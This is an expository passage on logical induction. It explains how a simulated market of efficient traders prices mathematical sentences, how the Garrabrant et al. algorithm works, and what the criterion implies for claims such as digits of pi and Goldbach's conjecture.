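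So the reasoner must be able to do calculations that the traders cannot. One possible limit on the traders is polynomial time, and Garrabrant and colleagues say they chose it because polynomial-time functions have convenient closure properties. For instance, a polynomial-time program that uses another as a subroutine still runs in polynomial time. They got the idea of using computational complexity partly from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who argued in 2013 that it must have a role in any account of logical uncertainty.

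*Logical Induction* doesn't treat the polynomial-time limit on traders as essential. A stricter limit, such as a number of steps proportional to n², would give "dumber" inductors that run faster, and a looser one would give better inductors that run more slowly. If the traders had only linear time, the same method of building a market would work, but the prices would lack some of the properties that the paper proves. Polynomial time can still be slow, since a trader who takes n^100 steps on day n counts as efficient but needs about 10^30 steps on day 2.

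Because only unlimited gains count, a reasoner can make many mistakes and still pass. She could price a claim and its negation at 60 cents each for a year, losing 20 cents on every pair she buys, as long as she eventually stops. If she never stopped, she would fail, because a trader could sell her one pair a day and gain 20 cents a day without limit and at no risk.

She also could not keep quoting 70 cents forever for each new digit claim. If the digits are as unpredictable as they seem, a trader who sells her a share in each claim will have to pay out on about one in ten, for an average gain of 60 cents a share. (The trader has to limit the number of unsettled bets held at once to keep the risk bounded.) Good's and Hacking's rules could not handle this case.

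Garrabrant and colleagues list seventeen properties that they or earlier writers have wanted from reasoning under logical uncertainty. They built only two into their framework, computability and resistance to efficient traders, and proved that ten more follow. They take this as evidence that the criterion captures part of good reasoning. The evidence is fairly good, because the ten include properties that don't look like betting, such as calibration and trust in one's own future beliefs. The remaining five include efficiency and the ability to focus one's thinking on the claims that matter for a decision.

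### A later criterion, for choices

The logical induction criterion applies to prices and doesn't specify how a reasoner should act on them. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) proposes a criterion for choices instead. Its agent faces a series of decisions. For each one, it picks an option, estimates the reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and then receives the actual reward. The agent also considers a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and predicts its reward.

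The agent must meet two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates do not exceed its rewards on average.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must have tested it by following its recommendations. The hypothesis's record in those tests (total rewards minus total promises) must fall without limit over the rounds in which the agent rejects it.

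They illustrate this with bets on pi. In round t the agent can take a sure payment or a bet that pays 1 if the 2^t-th binary digit of pi is 1, and 0 otherwise. One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises exactly that amount. The payment always matches the promise, so the agent can't keep estimating less than the sure payment. Another hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises 0.49. If the agent has no way to predict the digits, this hypothesis will earn about 0.5 on average when tested, so the agent must eventually estimate at least 0.49. The same goes for promises of 0.499, 0.4999 and so on.

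In the limit, the agent's estimates must therefore be at least the larger of 0.5 and the sure payment, and its average reward must match its average estimate. This requires the agent to take the bet when the sure payment is below 0.5 and refuse it when the payment is above 0.5, except in a fraction of rounds that shrinks to zero.

This criterion does not use what the agent would have earned from an option it did not take, which helps when the payoffs depend on the agent's own choice. Suppose one option pays 0.5 for certain, and the other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 if it doesn't. A logically omniscient agent would know what each option pays and which one it will choose, but then it would do better to choose the other, which is a contradiction. An agent that meets this criterion learns to take the 0.5. More generally, if it can efficiently identify an option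 that guarantees some amount in each round, it will earn at least that much on average, so nobody can keep taking money from it through Dutch books.

Oesterheld and colleagues also show how much more computation the agent needs than its hypotheses do. If each hypothesis runs in time proportional to g(t), an agent can meet the criterion in time g(t) multiplied by a factor that grows as slowly as one likes. But except in trivial cases, it cannot do so in time proportional to g(t) itself.

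However, the new criterion does not ensure that the prices of related claims fit together, which is an important gap for someone pricing mathematical claims. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether they could modify it to guarantee the kind of coherence that logical inductors have.

### Is a long-run test too weak?

Both criteria concern infinite sequences, but anyone betting on Goldbach's conjecture has to name a price today. Garber saw this difficulty with an earlier idea, that a rational person need not be coherent now as long as she tries to become so. The theorems of probability would then apply only "at the end of inquiry", and we could say little about what her beliefs should be like at any given time. He thought this unattractive but tolerable.

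The logical induction criterion requires more than eventually pricing every theorem correctly. A reasoner could do that by pricing every sentence at 50 cents until someone proves or refutes it, then moving the price to $1 or $0. But suppose a certain slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, with no general proof that it does. Each day, the reasoner must price a new claim that the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n. The claim takes only a moment to write down, but proving it may require running the program for 2^n days.

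A trader buys one share in today's claim for 50 cents, waits for the proof, and then buys a share in that day's claim. She gains 50 cents each time and never has more than 50 cents at risk, so she exploits this reasoner. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor's price for the nth claim, on day n, must approach $1 as n grows, no matter how much later the proof arrives. The criterion therefore constrains the prices of claims that nobody has yet proved.

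The logical induction criterion sets no deadline for prices to become good. A logical inductor could misprice the first billion claims, since a trader's winnings can be enormous as long as they are finite. Any finite record of prices could be the beginning of a logical inductor's, so we could never show from the record alone that a reasoner fails the test. Garrabrant and colleagues concede that their algorithm has an "abysmal runtime" and that nobody can compute in general how long its prices take to become good. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory puts no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do and gives no useful estimate of how much computation a particular task requires.

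Oesterheld and colleagues answer that no theory could tell us in practice what odds to offer a colleague on Goldbach's conjecture. They state this without proof, but the program with the digit of pi written into it suggests why it is plausible. If a conjecture is either true or false as a matter of arithmetic, then either the trivial program that always quotes $1 or the one that always quotes $0 prices it perfectly. A test based only on that price would rank the lucky program above every careful method, so we need many claims to tell them apart.

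This is a good reason to judge a method by a sequence of prices, but not to require that the sequence be infinite. A bettor would get more use from a bound on how much particular traders could win from her in her first thousand bets. As a practical experiment along these lines, Garrabrant and colleagues suggest choosing a narrow area of reasoning and a collection of very fast traders, finding approximately stable prices by standard methods, and checking whether those prices come to follow the logical patterns in that area.

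## Computing the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by writing out an algorithm that computes one. The algorithm simulates a market that every efficient trader eventually joins, and each day it sets prices at which the traders' combined orders can gain almost nothing. All the traders are programs inside the simulation, and no outside bettor takes part. The algorithm has three parts:

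- MarketMaker takes one trader's orders for the day and finds prices at which that trader can gain almost nothing, whichever sentences are true.
- Budgeter shrinks a trader's orders so that its losses never exceed a fixed budget.
- TradingFirm adds up the budgeted traders to make a single large trader, with less weight for those further down the list.

MarketMaker sets its prices against the firm, so it never has to deal with more than one trader.

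### A market in one sentence

Suppose only two traders, A and B, trade shares in a single sentence. At a price of p dollars, A orders 0.6 − p shares and B orders 3 × (0.2 − p), where a negative order is a sale. A buys below 60 cents and sells above, so it behaves like someone who thinks the sentence is 60% likely. B behaves like someone who thinks it is 20% likely, and it trades three times as many shares as A for the same gap between price and estimate.

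| Price | A orders | B orders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cents | +0.4 | 0 | +0.4 |
| 30 cents | +0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 40 cents | +0.2 | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| 60 cents | 0 | −1.2 | −1.2 |

The total is 1.2 − 4p, so the orders cancel at 30 cents. That price is the average of the two opinions, weighted by how heavily each trader trades: (1 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.2)/4 = 0.3. A pays 9 cents for 0.3 of a share, and B receives 9 cents for selling it. If the sentence is true, A gains 21 cents and B loses 21. If it is false, A loses 9 cents and B gains 9, so their combined gain is zero in both cases.

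Sometimes no price makes the orders cancel. If A and B each buy one share whatever the price, MarketMaker sets the price at $1, so they break even if the sentence is true and lose $1 a share if it is false. If both sell whatever the price, MarketMaker sets it at $0, so they receive nothing for shares on which they might owe $1 each.

### Prices for many sentences

When there is only one sentence to price, a suitable price exists as long as the total order varies continuously with the price. The total must be positive at $1, negative at $0, or zero at some price from $0 to $1.

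With many sentences, an order for one can depend on the prices of others, as with the trader who compares a sentence with its double negation. Moving one price to balance the orders for that sentence may then unbalance the rest. Garrabrant and colleagues handle this with Brouwer's fixed point theorem, which says that any continuous map from a solid cube to itself, in any number of dimensions, leaves at least one point where it was. A list of prices for m sentences is a point in an m-dimensional cube whose sides run from 0 to 1. Their map adds the number of shares ordered to each price and cuts off the result at 0 and 1:

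new price = max(0, min(1, old price + shares ordered at the old prices)).

(Adding shares to dollars is odd, as they acknowledge, but only the direction of the change matters.)

At a fixed point, the map leaves every price unchanged. The map raises the price of any sentence the trader is buying unless it is already $1, and lowers the price of any sentence the trader is selling unless it is already $0. So at a fixed point the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, and cannot gain in any world.

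Brouwer's theorem guarantees that the fixed point exists but doesn't provide a way to find it. Applying the map repeatedly can fail to reach it, even for A and B. Their total order is 1.2 − 4p, so the map sends p to 1.2 − 3p, cut off at 0 and 1. Starting at 20 cents, the price goes to 60 cents, then $0, then $1, and keeps alternating between $0 and $1 without ever settling at the fixed point, 30 cents.

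MarketMaker therefore uses brute force, trying finite lists of rational prices one by one until it finds one where the trader's orders for day n can gain at most 2^−n dollars in any world. The search ends because the orders vary continuously with the prices, so any prices close enough to the fixed point qualify. MarketMaker can check each list in finite time because only the sentences in the day's orders affect the gain, and m sentences have at most 2^m combinations of true and false.

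Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh describe this as a search in Farey order, which takes fractions with small denominators first. If A and B were the whole market, such a search would give these results:

| Day | Largest gain allowed | Acceptable prices | First fraction found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 cents | 15.3 to 53.4 cents | 1/2 |
| 2 | 25 cents | 22.0 to 44.2 cents | 1/3 |
| 10 | about 0.1 cents | 29.97 to 30.08 cents | 3/10 |

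The early prices depend heavily on the order of the search. At 50 cents on day 1, the two traders sell 0.8 shares between them and would gain 40 cents if the sentence were false, which is within that day's limit of 50 cents. But the daily limits of $1/2, $1/4, $1/8 and so on add up to less than $1 over any number of days, so the trader that MarketMaker faces gains less than $1 in total in every world.

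MarketMaker gives a price of $0 to every sentence that does not appear in the active traders' orders that day, even "1 + 1 = 2".

### Limiting a trader's losses

MarketMaker can defeat any one trader, but a logical inductor has to withstand infinitely many. Adding up their orders would not work, because one trader's losses can offset another's gains. If one trader gained $1 a day and another lost $1 a day, combined they would gain nothing, and MarketMaker could set prices that the first trader was exploiting.

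Budgeter prevents this by giving each trader a budget of b dollars. In each plausible world, the trader's remaining money is b plus the value of its holdings so far. Budgeter compares this with what the day's orders would lose in that world. If the loss would exceed the remaining money in some plausible world, Budgeter shrinks all the day's orders by the same factor until the trader can afford them in every plausible world:

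factor = the smallest value, over plausible worlds, of 1 / max(1, loss today ÷ money left).

Budgeter also tracks how the trader would have done if its orders had not been shrunk. Once those original orders would have used up the budget in a world that was plausible at the time, Budgeter cancels all the trader's orders from the next day on. A trader that orders more than it can afford therefore gets one reduced set of orders and can never trade again.

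To see the effect on prices, suppose A and B start with $1 each and trade on a new sentence every day, and the deductive process refutes each sentence the day after.

| Day | A's money in the morning | A buys | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.00 | 0.3 shares | 30 cents |
| 2 | 91 cents | 0.3 shares | 30 cents |
| 11 | 10 cents | 0.3 shares | 30 cents |
| 12 | 1 cent | about 0.05 shares | about 21.5 cents |
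| 13 onwards | 0 | nothing | 20 cents |

A loses 9 cents a day for 11 days. On day 12 it has one cent left, so Budgeter cuts A's order to what one cent will buy. From day 13 only B is trading, and the price equals B's estimate.

Budgeter doesn't change a trader's orders if the trader's plausible net worth always stays above −b dollars. A trader that exploits the market has bounded losses by definition, so some whole-dollar budget is always large enough for it. The trader in the previous section that buys "1 + 1 = 2" every day at 50 cents risks at most $4.50, so with a budget of $5 it keeps buying forever. With a budget of $4, Budgeter would cancel its orders from day 9. The trader would keep its eight shares, and its total profit would be the $4 it made on them when the proof came.

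### Adding up the traders

TradingFirm uses a list of all the efficient traders. No algorithm can tell whether any given program runs in polynomial time, so each entry on the list pairs a program with a polynomial. On day n the firm runs the program for up to the number of steps the polynomial allows. If the program produces valid orders in time, the firm uses them. Otherwise that trader makes no trades that day. The list therefore contains only efficient traders and includes each of them at least once.

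The firm starts with the first trader on day 1 and adds one more each day. The amount a trader will have to risk before making a profit is unknown, so the firm runs a copy of each trader with every budget: $1, $2, $3 and so on. It multiplies the orders of trader k with budget b by 2^−(k+b) before adding them to the total.

These weights limit what the firm can lose. Trader 1's $1 copy has a weight of 1/4, so the firm can lose at most 25 cents on it. The firm can also lose up to 25 cents on the $2 copy, which has a weight of 1/8, and about 19 cents on the $3 copy. It can lose at most $1 on all of trader 1's copies together, 50 cents on trader 2's, 25 cents on trader 3's, and so on, for a total of $2.

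Although each trader has infinitely many copies, the firm can add up their orders in finite time. On any given day, it can compute an upper bound on how much the trader could have lost by then. Copies with budgets above that bound all place the same orders, so the firm adds their weights and treats them as one copy.

A trader loses influence gradually as it loses money, because its copies drop out one by one. The $1 copy carries half of the trader's total weight, the $2 copy a quarter and the $3 copy an eighth, so each dollar lost roughly halves the weight that remains. If A and B started with equal weight in the firm and A kept losing, the price would fall from 30 cents to about 25.7 cents after A had lost $1, about 23.1 cents after $2, and 20.01 cents after $10. Winning does not increase a trader's weight, but it lets the trader place larger orders if its program specifies them.

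The traders on the list do not have to predict anything, so they can be as simple as the one that compares a sentence with its double negation. Garrabrant and colleagues contrast this with the usual way of combining experts, in which each expert makes forecasts. They point out that their algorithm receives only statements like "sentence 92,305 or sentence 19,666 is true" from a theorem prover. It does not interpret the sentences.

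### Why no efficient trader can exploit the prices

Each day, TradingFirm writes its orders as formulas that use the prices of earlier days and leave today's prices as unknowns. MarketMaker tries candidate prices in these formulas until it finds a list that qualifies. That list becomes the day's prices, and TradingFirm uses it to update each trader's holdings for tomorrow.

The proof that no efficient trader exploits these prices is by contradiction:

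1. Suppose that one does, and that it is number k on the list. The firm ignores its orders before day k, but this changes its net worth by only a finite amount, so it still exploits the prices.
2. Its losses are bounded, so Budgeter never interferes with its copy for some large enough budget b. That copy also exploits the prices.
3. The firm includes the copy with weight 2^−(k+b), and all the other copies together can lose at most $2. The firm's gains must therefore grow without limit.
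4. But MarketMaker keeps the firm's total gain below $1 in every world, which is a contradiction.

The same numbers limit how much each trader can win. If a copy gains G dollars, the firm gains at least G × 2^−(k+b) − 2 dollars. The firm's gain must be less than $1, so G is less than 3 × 2^(k+b). This limit is $98,304 for trader number 10 with a budget of $5, and about $7.6 × 10^30 for trader number 100 with a budget of $1. A useful pattern that only a trader far down the list can recognise may therefore take a very long time to affect the prices.

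### Why orders must not jump

The trader with unlimited time in the previous section made money on a sentence like "my price today is below 50 cents" by calculating the price in advance. A trader could make money on this sentence without calculating anything if its orders could jump as the price changed. It would buy one share if the price was below 50 cents and sell one otherwise.

| Price | The sentence is | The trader | Its gain |
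|---|---|---|---|
| 49 cents | true | buys one share | 51 cents |
| 50 cents | false | sells one share | 50 cents |
| 51 cents | false | sells one share | 51 cents |

The order is never zero, so no price clears the market. At any price, the trader would gain at least 50 cents, which is more than MarketMaker may allow from day 2 on. A trader like this would exploit any market.

Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require the formulas for orders to be continuous in the prices. A trader can build them from prices, rational numbers, addition, multiplication, the larger of two numbers, and 1/max(1, x), which never divides by anything smaller than 1. In effect, the trader sees prices with only finite precision, because a small enough change in price hardly changes the trader's order.

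The nearest permitted trader buys one share below 49 cents, sells one above 51, and orders 100 × (0.5 − p) shares at a price of p dollars in between. At 50 cents it orders nothing, so that price clears the market. The sentence is false at that price, which makes 50 cents far too much to pay for a share, but the trader does not sell.

Another trader might notice and sell one share every day whatever the price. The two traders' orders then cancel when 100 × (0.5 − p) = 1, which gives a price of 49 cents. At that price the sentence is true, and the seller loses 51 cents. A small change in price can turn a good bet into a bad one, so neither trader can rely on making a profit.

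Garrabrant and colleagues prove a more general result for any fraction p between 0 and 1. If the nth sentence in a sequence says that its own price on day n is below p, then a logical inductor's price for that sentence on day n tends to p as n grows. If the price were a cent or more below p on infinitely many days, the sentences for those days would be true, and a trader could keep buying them at a profit. The one-cent gap would let the trader increase its orders smoothly as the price falls below p. If the price were a cent or more above p on infinitely many days, the sentences for those days would be false, and a trader could profit by selling them.

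If the threshold is 80 cents, the price ends up so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can predict which side it will fall on. The proportion of these sentences that are true keeps returning to about 80%.

A less strict rule might also work. Garrabrant and colleagues mention that a trader could accept any order within a range at a given price. At exactly 50 cents, the jumping trader would accept anything from buying one share to selling one. That range includes not trading, so the market would clear.

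Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh restate the algorithm with a different budgeting rule, which drops an order the trader cannot afford instead of shrinking it. They write that their changes make no difference, but this one seems to bring the jumps back. Suppose that a trader with $1 orders two shares at any price, and another with plenty of money sells 1.5 shares at any price. Up to 50 cents, the buyer can afford its order and wants half a share more than is for sale. Above 50 cents, the order is dropped and the 1.5 shares have no buyer, so no price clears the market. If Budgeter shrinks the order instead, then at a price p above 50 cents the buyer spends its dollar on 1/p shares, and the market clears at about 67 cents.

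### How long it takes

Garrabrant and colleagues give no formula for the algorithm's running time. They note that it depends heavily on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and fractions, but they do not specify that order.

The search clearly takes the most computation, though. Suppose the firm trades in 20 sentences on day 10, and MarketMaker tries every price in steps of 1/1,024 of a dollar. It then has about 10^60 price lists to check, each in about a million combinations of true and false. Solving equations instead of searching might help if orders depended on prices in a simple enough way. For A and B, one division gives the answer. But Budgeter would still have to find each trader's worst plausible world, and no known method does that quickly for every set of logical constraints.

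Garrabrant and colleagues expect a trade-off between the time spent computing each day's prices and the number of days the prices take to become accurate, but they leave it to others to work out the details. They prove that for every logical inductor over a theory that can describe computations, such as Peano arithmetic, no program can compute, for every theorem and margin of error, a day after which the theorem's price stays within that margin of $1.

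If a program could compute the deadline after which a theorem's price stays within any given margin of $1, we could use it to decide whether any sentence is a theorem. We would run two searches side by side, one for a proof and the other for a day when the price is below $1 by at least some margin whose deadline has passed. If the sentence is a theorem, only the first search succeeds. If it is not, a logical inductor's price for it tends to a limit below $1, so the second search eventually succeeds. But no program can decide which sentences are theorems of Peano arithmetic, so no program can compute the deadlines.

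The algorithm's bounds limit how often it can underprice a sentence after the proof has arrived. A trader that buys one share of the proved sentence every day cannot lose money, so a budget of $1 is enough. If this trader is number k on the list, it gains less than 3 × 2^(k+1) dollars in total. It gains at least 10 cents on any day when the price is 90 cents or less, so there are fewer than 60 × 2^k such days after it joins the market. For k = 100 the limit is about 7.6 × 10^31 days, and it does not determine when those days occur.

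### A version that runs

People can run the algorithm on small examples. PyPI's *Logical induction in Python*, an entry in the public index of Python software, offers a direct implementation whose author put simplicity ahead of efficiency. Its sample program carries out two updates on sentences about the colour of the sky:

| | "The sky is blue" | "The sky is blue or the sky is green" |
|---|---|---|
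| After update 1 | $1 | $0 |
| After update 2 | $0 | $1 |

The longer sentence is true whenever the shorter one is, so its price should be at least as high. The prices in the first row break this implication rule by the largest possible amount. But the criterion permits any finite run of bad prices, and two updates are too few to test the algorithm.

These prices are also hard to interpret. In their shorter 2017 paper, Garrabrant and colleagues concede that the way their algorithm updates its beliefs is "not very transparent". A price may move because a new theorem was proved, a trader ran out of money, a new trader joined, or just because of the order in which MarketMaker tries fractions.

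### Every logical inductor is a market

Someone might find a quite different way to compute prices that satisfy the criterion. A market that includes every efficient trader could still have produced the same prices if we added one more trader.

For example, suppose that A and B are the existing traders and some other method prices their sentence at 45 cents. At that price A and B together sell 0.6 shares, so the extra trader, C, must buy 0.6. If C orders 3p − 0.75 shares, it buys 0.6 at 45 cents, and the three traders' orders total 0.45 − p, which is zero only at 45 cents. With more sentences and more traders, C still takes the opposite side of everyone else's combined orders at the prices we want.

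C loses whatever the other traders gain, and it can only continue while it has money. If an efficient trader could exploit the prices, C's losses could grow without limit and exhaust any budget. Otherwise, each budgeted trader's gains have an upper limit, and we can give C enough money to cover the others' total gains as long as that total is finite.

With infinitely many traders, this last condition can fail even if each trader's gains are limited. The limits may grow so fast down the list that the total is infinite, despite weights like those of TradingFirm. We can avoid this by choosing weights that shrink fast enough for the particular prices we want to reproduce, but those weights may not be computable.

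This does not give a faster way to compute a logical inductor, because C needs the prices before it can place its orders.

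## Judging the price of a single undecided claim

Nobody can run the algorithm for long enough to see what it would charge for a conjecture. But Garrabrant and colleagues prove many facts about prices from the criterion alone, so these hold for every logical inductor, however someone computes it. Most of the proofs describe a trader who would exploit the market if the prices behaved differently. What price to expect depends on the kind of claim:

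| Kind of claim | Price before anyone settles it | Price in the end |
|---|---|---|
| One of an easily listed sequence of theorems | near $1 | $1 |
| One of a sequence that looks random, with a fraction p true | near p | $0 or $1 |
| Independent of the axioms | not determined | above $0 and below $1 |

### Every price settles down

The price of any single sentence tends to a limit. Suppose instead that a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 forever. A trader could buy one share each time it fell and sell it each time it rose, making at least 20 cents a round whether or not the sentence is true. She would exploit the market, because her profit would grow without limit while she never had more than 40 cents at risk.

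Holding only one share at a time limits the trader's possible losses. Garrabrant and colleagues describe another trader, who buys 10 shares on consecutive days before selling them, then 100, then 1,000. If she buys at 40 cents and sells at 60, every batch makes a profit. But by the end of the third round of buying she has $400 at stake and only $22 of earlier profits to set against it, and the gap grows with later batches. Her possible losses have no limit, so she does not exploit the market.

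A price can still swing widely many times before it settles, and the theorem gives no date by which it must.

### Theorems that are easy to list

The slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2 is an example of a general result that Garrabrant and colleagues call provability induction. Suppose a program can write down the nth sentence of a sequence in time polynomial in n. If the axioms prove every sentence in the sequence, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches $1 as n grows. If the axioms refute every sentence, that price approaches $0.

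The length of the proofs makes no difference, even if the 20th arrives only on day 10^19. The trader who exploited a steady price of 50 cents for the slow program's claims did so by waiting for each proof before buying again. The same strategy would work if the day's claim cost less than 99 cents, or any other fixed amount below $1, on infinitely many days.

Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how G. H. Hardy might have come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often stated results without proof. After verifying enough of them, Hardy had reason to believe the next one even if its proof was far beyond him.

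The result doesn't depend on pricing exactly the nth claim on day n. The odd-numbered and even-numbered claims each form an easily listed sequence, so the market must eventually learn to price two new claims a day correctly. The same argument works for n² claims by day n, or any other polynomial number. Once the market has learned the pattern, it also keeps the later claims near $1 while their proofs are pending.

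The sequence has to be easy to write down, but its members can be as hard to check as we like. If they are also easy to check, prices must approach $1 for the true ones and $0 for the false ones. The digits of pi are easy to check, because a program can compute the nth digit in time polynomial in n. It can therefore list the true sentences "the 1st digit is 1", "the 2nd digit is 4" and so on, and the price of the nth sentence on day n must approach $1. So 10 cents is not the right long-run price for "the nth digit is a 7" on day n, and could be right only for digits that traders cannot compute in time.

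### Claims that look random

Garrabrant and colleagues use the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast. In its usual version, Ack(n,n) is 3, 7 and 61 for n = 1, 2 and 3. For n = 4 it is a tower of seven 2s (2 to the power 2 to the power 2 and so on), minus 3. In principle, a calculation can settle the short sentence "The Ack(n,n)th digit of pi is a 7" for any n, but nobody knows a feasible way to do it from n = 4 onwards.

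Some of these claims are presumably true and others false, so provability induction does not apply. If nobody can tell which are which, 10 cents seems right for each of them. To prove that a logical inductor reaches this price, we need to define "nobody can tell".

Garrabrant and colleagues define it relative to the market. A rule for selecting claims gives the ith claim a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, and the weights must add up to infinity. An efficient program must be able to write the rule down, and the rule can use the market's prices so far, provided that the weights vary continuously with them. Let tᵢ be 1 if the ith claim is true and 0 if it is false. The sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p if, for every such rule,

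(w₁t₁ + … + wₙtₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ) → p.

A sequence of claims is pseudorandom if no efficient rule can pick out claims that are true more often or less often than the rest. In a sequence that alternates between true and false, half the claims are true, but the sequence isn't pseudorandom, because a rule that selects every second claim picks only true claims or only false ones.

If a sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p, the price of its nth claim on day n approaches p. Suppose the digit claims have a frequency of 10%, but the market prices them above 11 cents infinitely often. A trader can sell shares in them on some of those days, limiting her unsettled bets as she would against a steady price of 70 cents. Her choice of days is an efficient selection rule, so only about 10% of the claims she sells turn out true, and she exploits the market.

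This is why the definition lets selection rules depend on prices. Otherwise, the market's prices might be high on exactly the days when the claim was more likely to be true, and selling would not be profitable.

The price of each claim stays near 10 cents only until a calculation settles it. After that, it goes to $0 or $1.

The claim that the digits of pi at positions given by the Ackermann function are pseudorandom is an assumption. Even a proof that pi is normal would not establish it, because these positions are so far apart that every one of them could hold a 7 without changing the frequency of 7s in pi as a whole.

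The theorem also covers sequences whose frequency changes from claim to claim, such as claims that ever larger numbers are prime. But it guarantees only that the difference between price and frequency tends to zero. Yuan's guess of 1/ln N for the chance that N is prime also tends to zero as N grows, so pricing every such claim at $0 would satisfy the theorem too.

### Calibration, and how good prices can fail to show it

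Someone auditing a market might collect the claims it priced near 80 cents and count how many were true. If about 80% were, the prices are well calibrated. Suppose an easily listed sequence of decidable claims is priced so that the nth claim's price on day n is between 79 and 81 cents infinitely often. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if the proportion of truths among the claims priced in that range converges, its limit is between 79% and 81%. If the proportion does not converge, it still returns infinitely often to between 79% and 81%, or arbitrarily close to it.

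A reasoner can easily be well calibrated while mispricing every claim. Suppose a sequence alternates between obvious theorems and claims as unpredictable as coin tosses. A reasoner who prices them all at 75 cents is perfectly calibrated, because 75% of the claims are true. But she prices each theorem 25 cents too low and each unpredictable claim 25 cents too high.

A stronger theorem rules this out. For any of the selection rules described above, with pᵢ now standing for the price of the ith claim on day i, the market's bias is

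[w₁(p₁ − t₁) + … + wₙ(pₙ − tₙ)] / (w₁ + … + wₙ).

This average either converges to zero or, if it doesn't converge, comes arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often. In the example, selecting only the obvious theorems gives a steady bias of −25 cents, so a logical inductor could not keep pricing them at 75 cents.

The average can fail to converge. Garrabrant and colleagues construct such a sequence from blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 claims and so on. Every claim in the kth block is true exactly when the Ack(k,k)th digit of pi is even. A reasoner who cannot predict these digits should price each claim at 50 cents. The early claims in a large block don't help her with the later ones, because the block ends long before anyone could compute its digit.

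Here are invented results for six blocks, with the eventual profit or loss of someone who bought a share in every claim at 50 cents.

| Block | Claims in it | All of them are | True so far | Buyer's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | true | 100% | +$0.50 |
| 2 | 10 | false | 9.1% | −$4.50 |
| 3 | 100 | false | 0.9% | −$54.50 |
| 4 | 1,000 | true | 90.1% | +$445.50 |
| 5 | 10,000 | false | 9.0% | −$4,554.50 |
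| 6 | 100,000 | true | 90.9% | +$45,445.50 |

An auditor who checks after the fifth block finds that only 9% of the claims priced at 50 cents were true, while one who checks after the sixth finds that 91% were. The proportion passes through 50% in between (on day 20,220 it is exactly 10,110 out of 20,220), but an auditor is unlikely to check on such a day. The prices were still right throughout. The buyer doesn't exploit them, because her losses grow without limit just as her gains do.

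The auditor could allow for the blocks by checking each price conditional on how the earlier claims turned out. But the claims before the nth can turn out true or false in 2^(n−1) different combinations. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that small errors across so many combinations would make the check useless for judging the nth claim's own price.

Checking fewer claims works better. If the auditor selects claims far enough apart that an efficient program can find out how each one turned out before the next is due, the market's bias on them must tend to zero. A similar restriction on the selection rules gives a broader definition of pseudorandomness that can include the blocks. Under that definition, the price of each new claim in the blocks does approach 50 cents, again assuming that nobody can predict the digits.

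### Sentences the axioms never settle

An independent sentence has no proof or refutation to determine the limit of its price, but that limit cannot be $0 or $1. To show that it can't be $0, Garrabrant and colleagues describe a trader who starts with $1 and spends half of her remaining money on the sentence each time its price halves.

| Purchase | Price of the share | Spent so far | Net worth if the sentence is true |
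|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 50 cents | 50 cents | +$0.50 |
| 2nd | 25 cents | 75 cents | +$1.25 |
| 3rd | 12.5 cents | 87.5 cents | +$2.125 |
| 10th | about 0.1 cents | about 99.9 cents | about +$9.00 |

If the price tended to $0, a trader who buys one share at 50 cents, another at 25, another at 12.5 and so on could keep buying forever without spending more than $1 in total. The axioms never refute the sentence, so there is always a plausible world where it is true and each of her shares is worth $1. Her plausible net worth would have no upper limit, and she would exploit the market. By the same reasoning, the limit cannot be $1 unless the axioms prove the sentence, because a trader could sell one share at 50 cents, another at 75, another at 87.5 and so on.

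The more complicated a sentence is, the closer its limiting price can come to $0 or $1. Let κ be the sentence's complexity, roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. If the axioms do not refute the sentence, its limiting price is at least C × 2^−κ dollars, where C is a positive constant shared by all sentences. If the axioms do not prove it, the limiting price is at most $1 minus the same amount.

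These bounds rule out little except certainty. Even if C were 1, they would allow a sentence with a complexity of only 20 bits to have any limiting price from about $0.000001 to about $0.999999. The range is wider for more complex sentences.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove a related theorem about theories with infinitely many axioms, such as standard set theory. If a program can list the axioms and they are consistent with those the market already accepts, the limiting price of a bet that the first n are all true stays above some fixed positive amount, however large n is. The market therefore cannot settle on 50 cents for each axiom while treating them as unrelated, because a bet on the first ten would then cost about a tenth of a cent, and the price for the first n would tend to $0 as n grew.

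All of this concerns limits, so a logical inductor may still price an unrefuted sentence at $0 on a particular day, as long as the price later recovers.

### What happens to Goldbach's conjecture

If the market uses Peano arithmetic, and the axioms of Peano arithmetic are true of the whole numbers, then Goldbach's conjecture must fall into one of three cases.

| The conjecture is | What the list of proved sentences will contain | Limiting price |
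|---|---|---|
| true and provable | a proof of it | $1 |
| false | a refutation of it | $0 |
| true but unprovable | neither | above $0 and below $1 |

If Goldbach's conjecture is false, it can be refuted in Peano arithmetic. Some even number above 2 would not be the sum of two primes, a finite calculation would show this, and that calculation could be written as a proof in Peano arithmetic. So if the conjecture is independent of Peano arithmetic, it must be true. The twin prime conjecture, however, might be false without the axioms refuting it, because no finite calculation shows that a pair of twin primes is the last.

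In the third case, the conjecture is true but Peano arithmetic cannot prove it. For every n, it is still a theorem that the first n even numbers above 2 are all sums of two primes. These theorems are easy to list, so the price of the nth one on day n approaches $1. But the price of the conjecture itself, that every even number above 2 is such a sum, has a limit below $1. Peano arithmetic has models that contain extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary one, and in some of these models an extra number is a counterexample. The axioms cannot rule these models out, so the market has to give them some probability. A stronger set of axioms might prove the conjecture, and the price would then approach $1 in a logical inductor that used those axioms.

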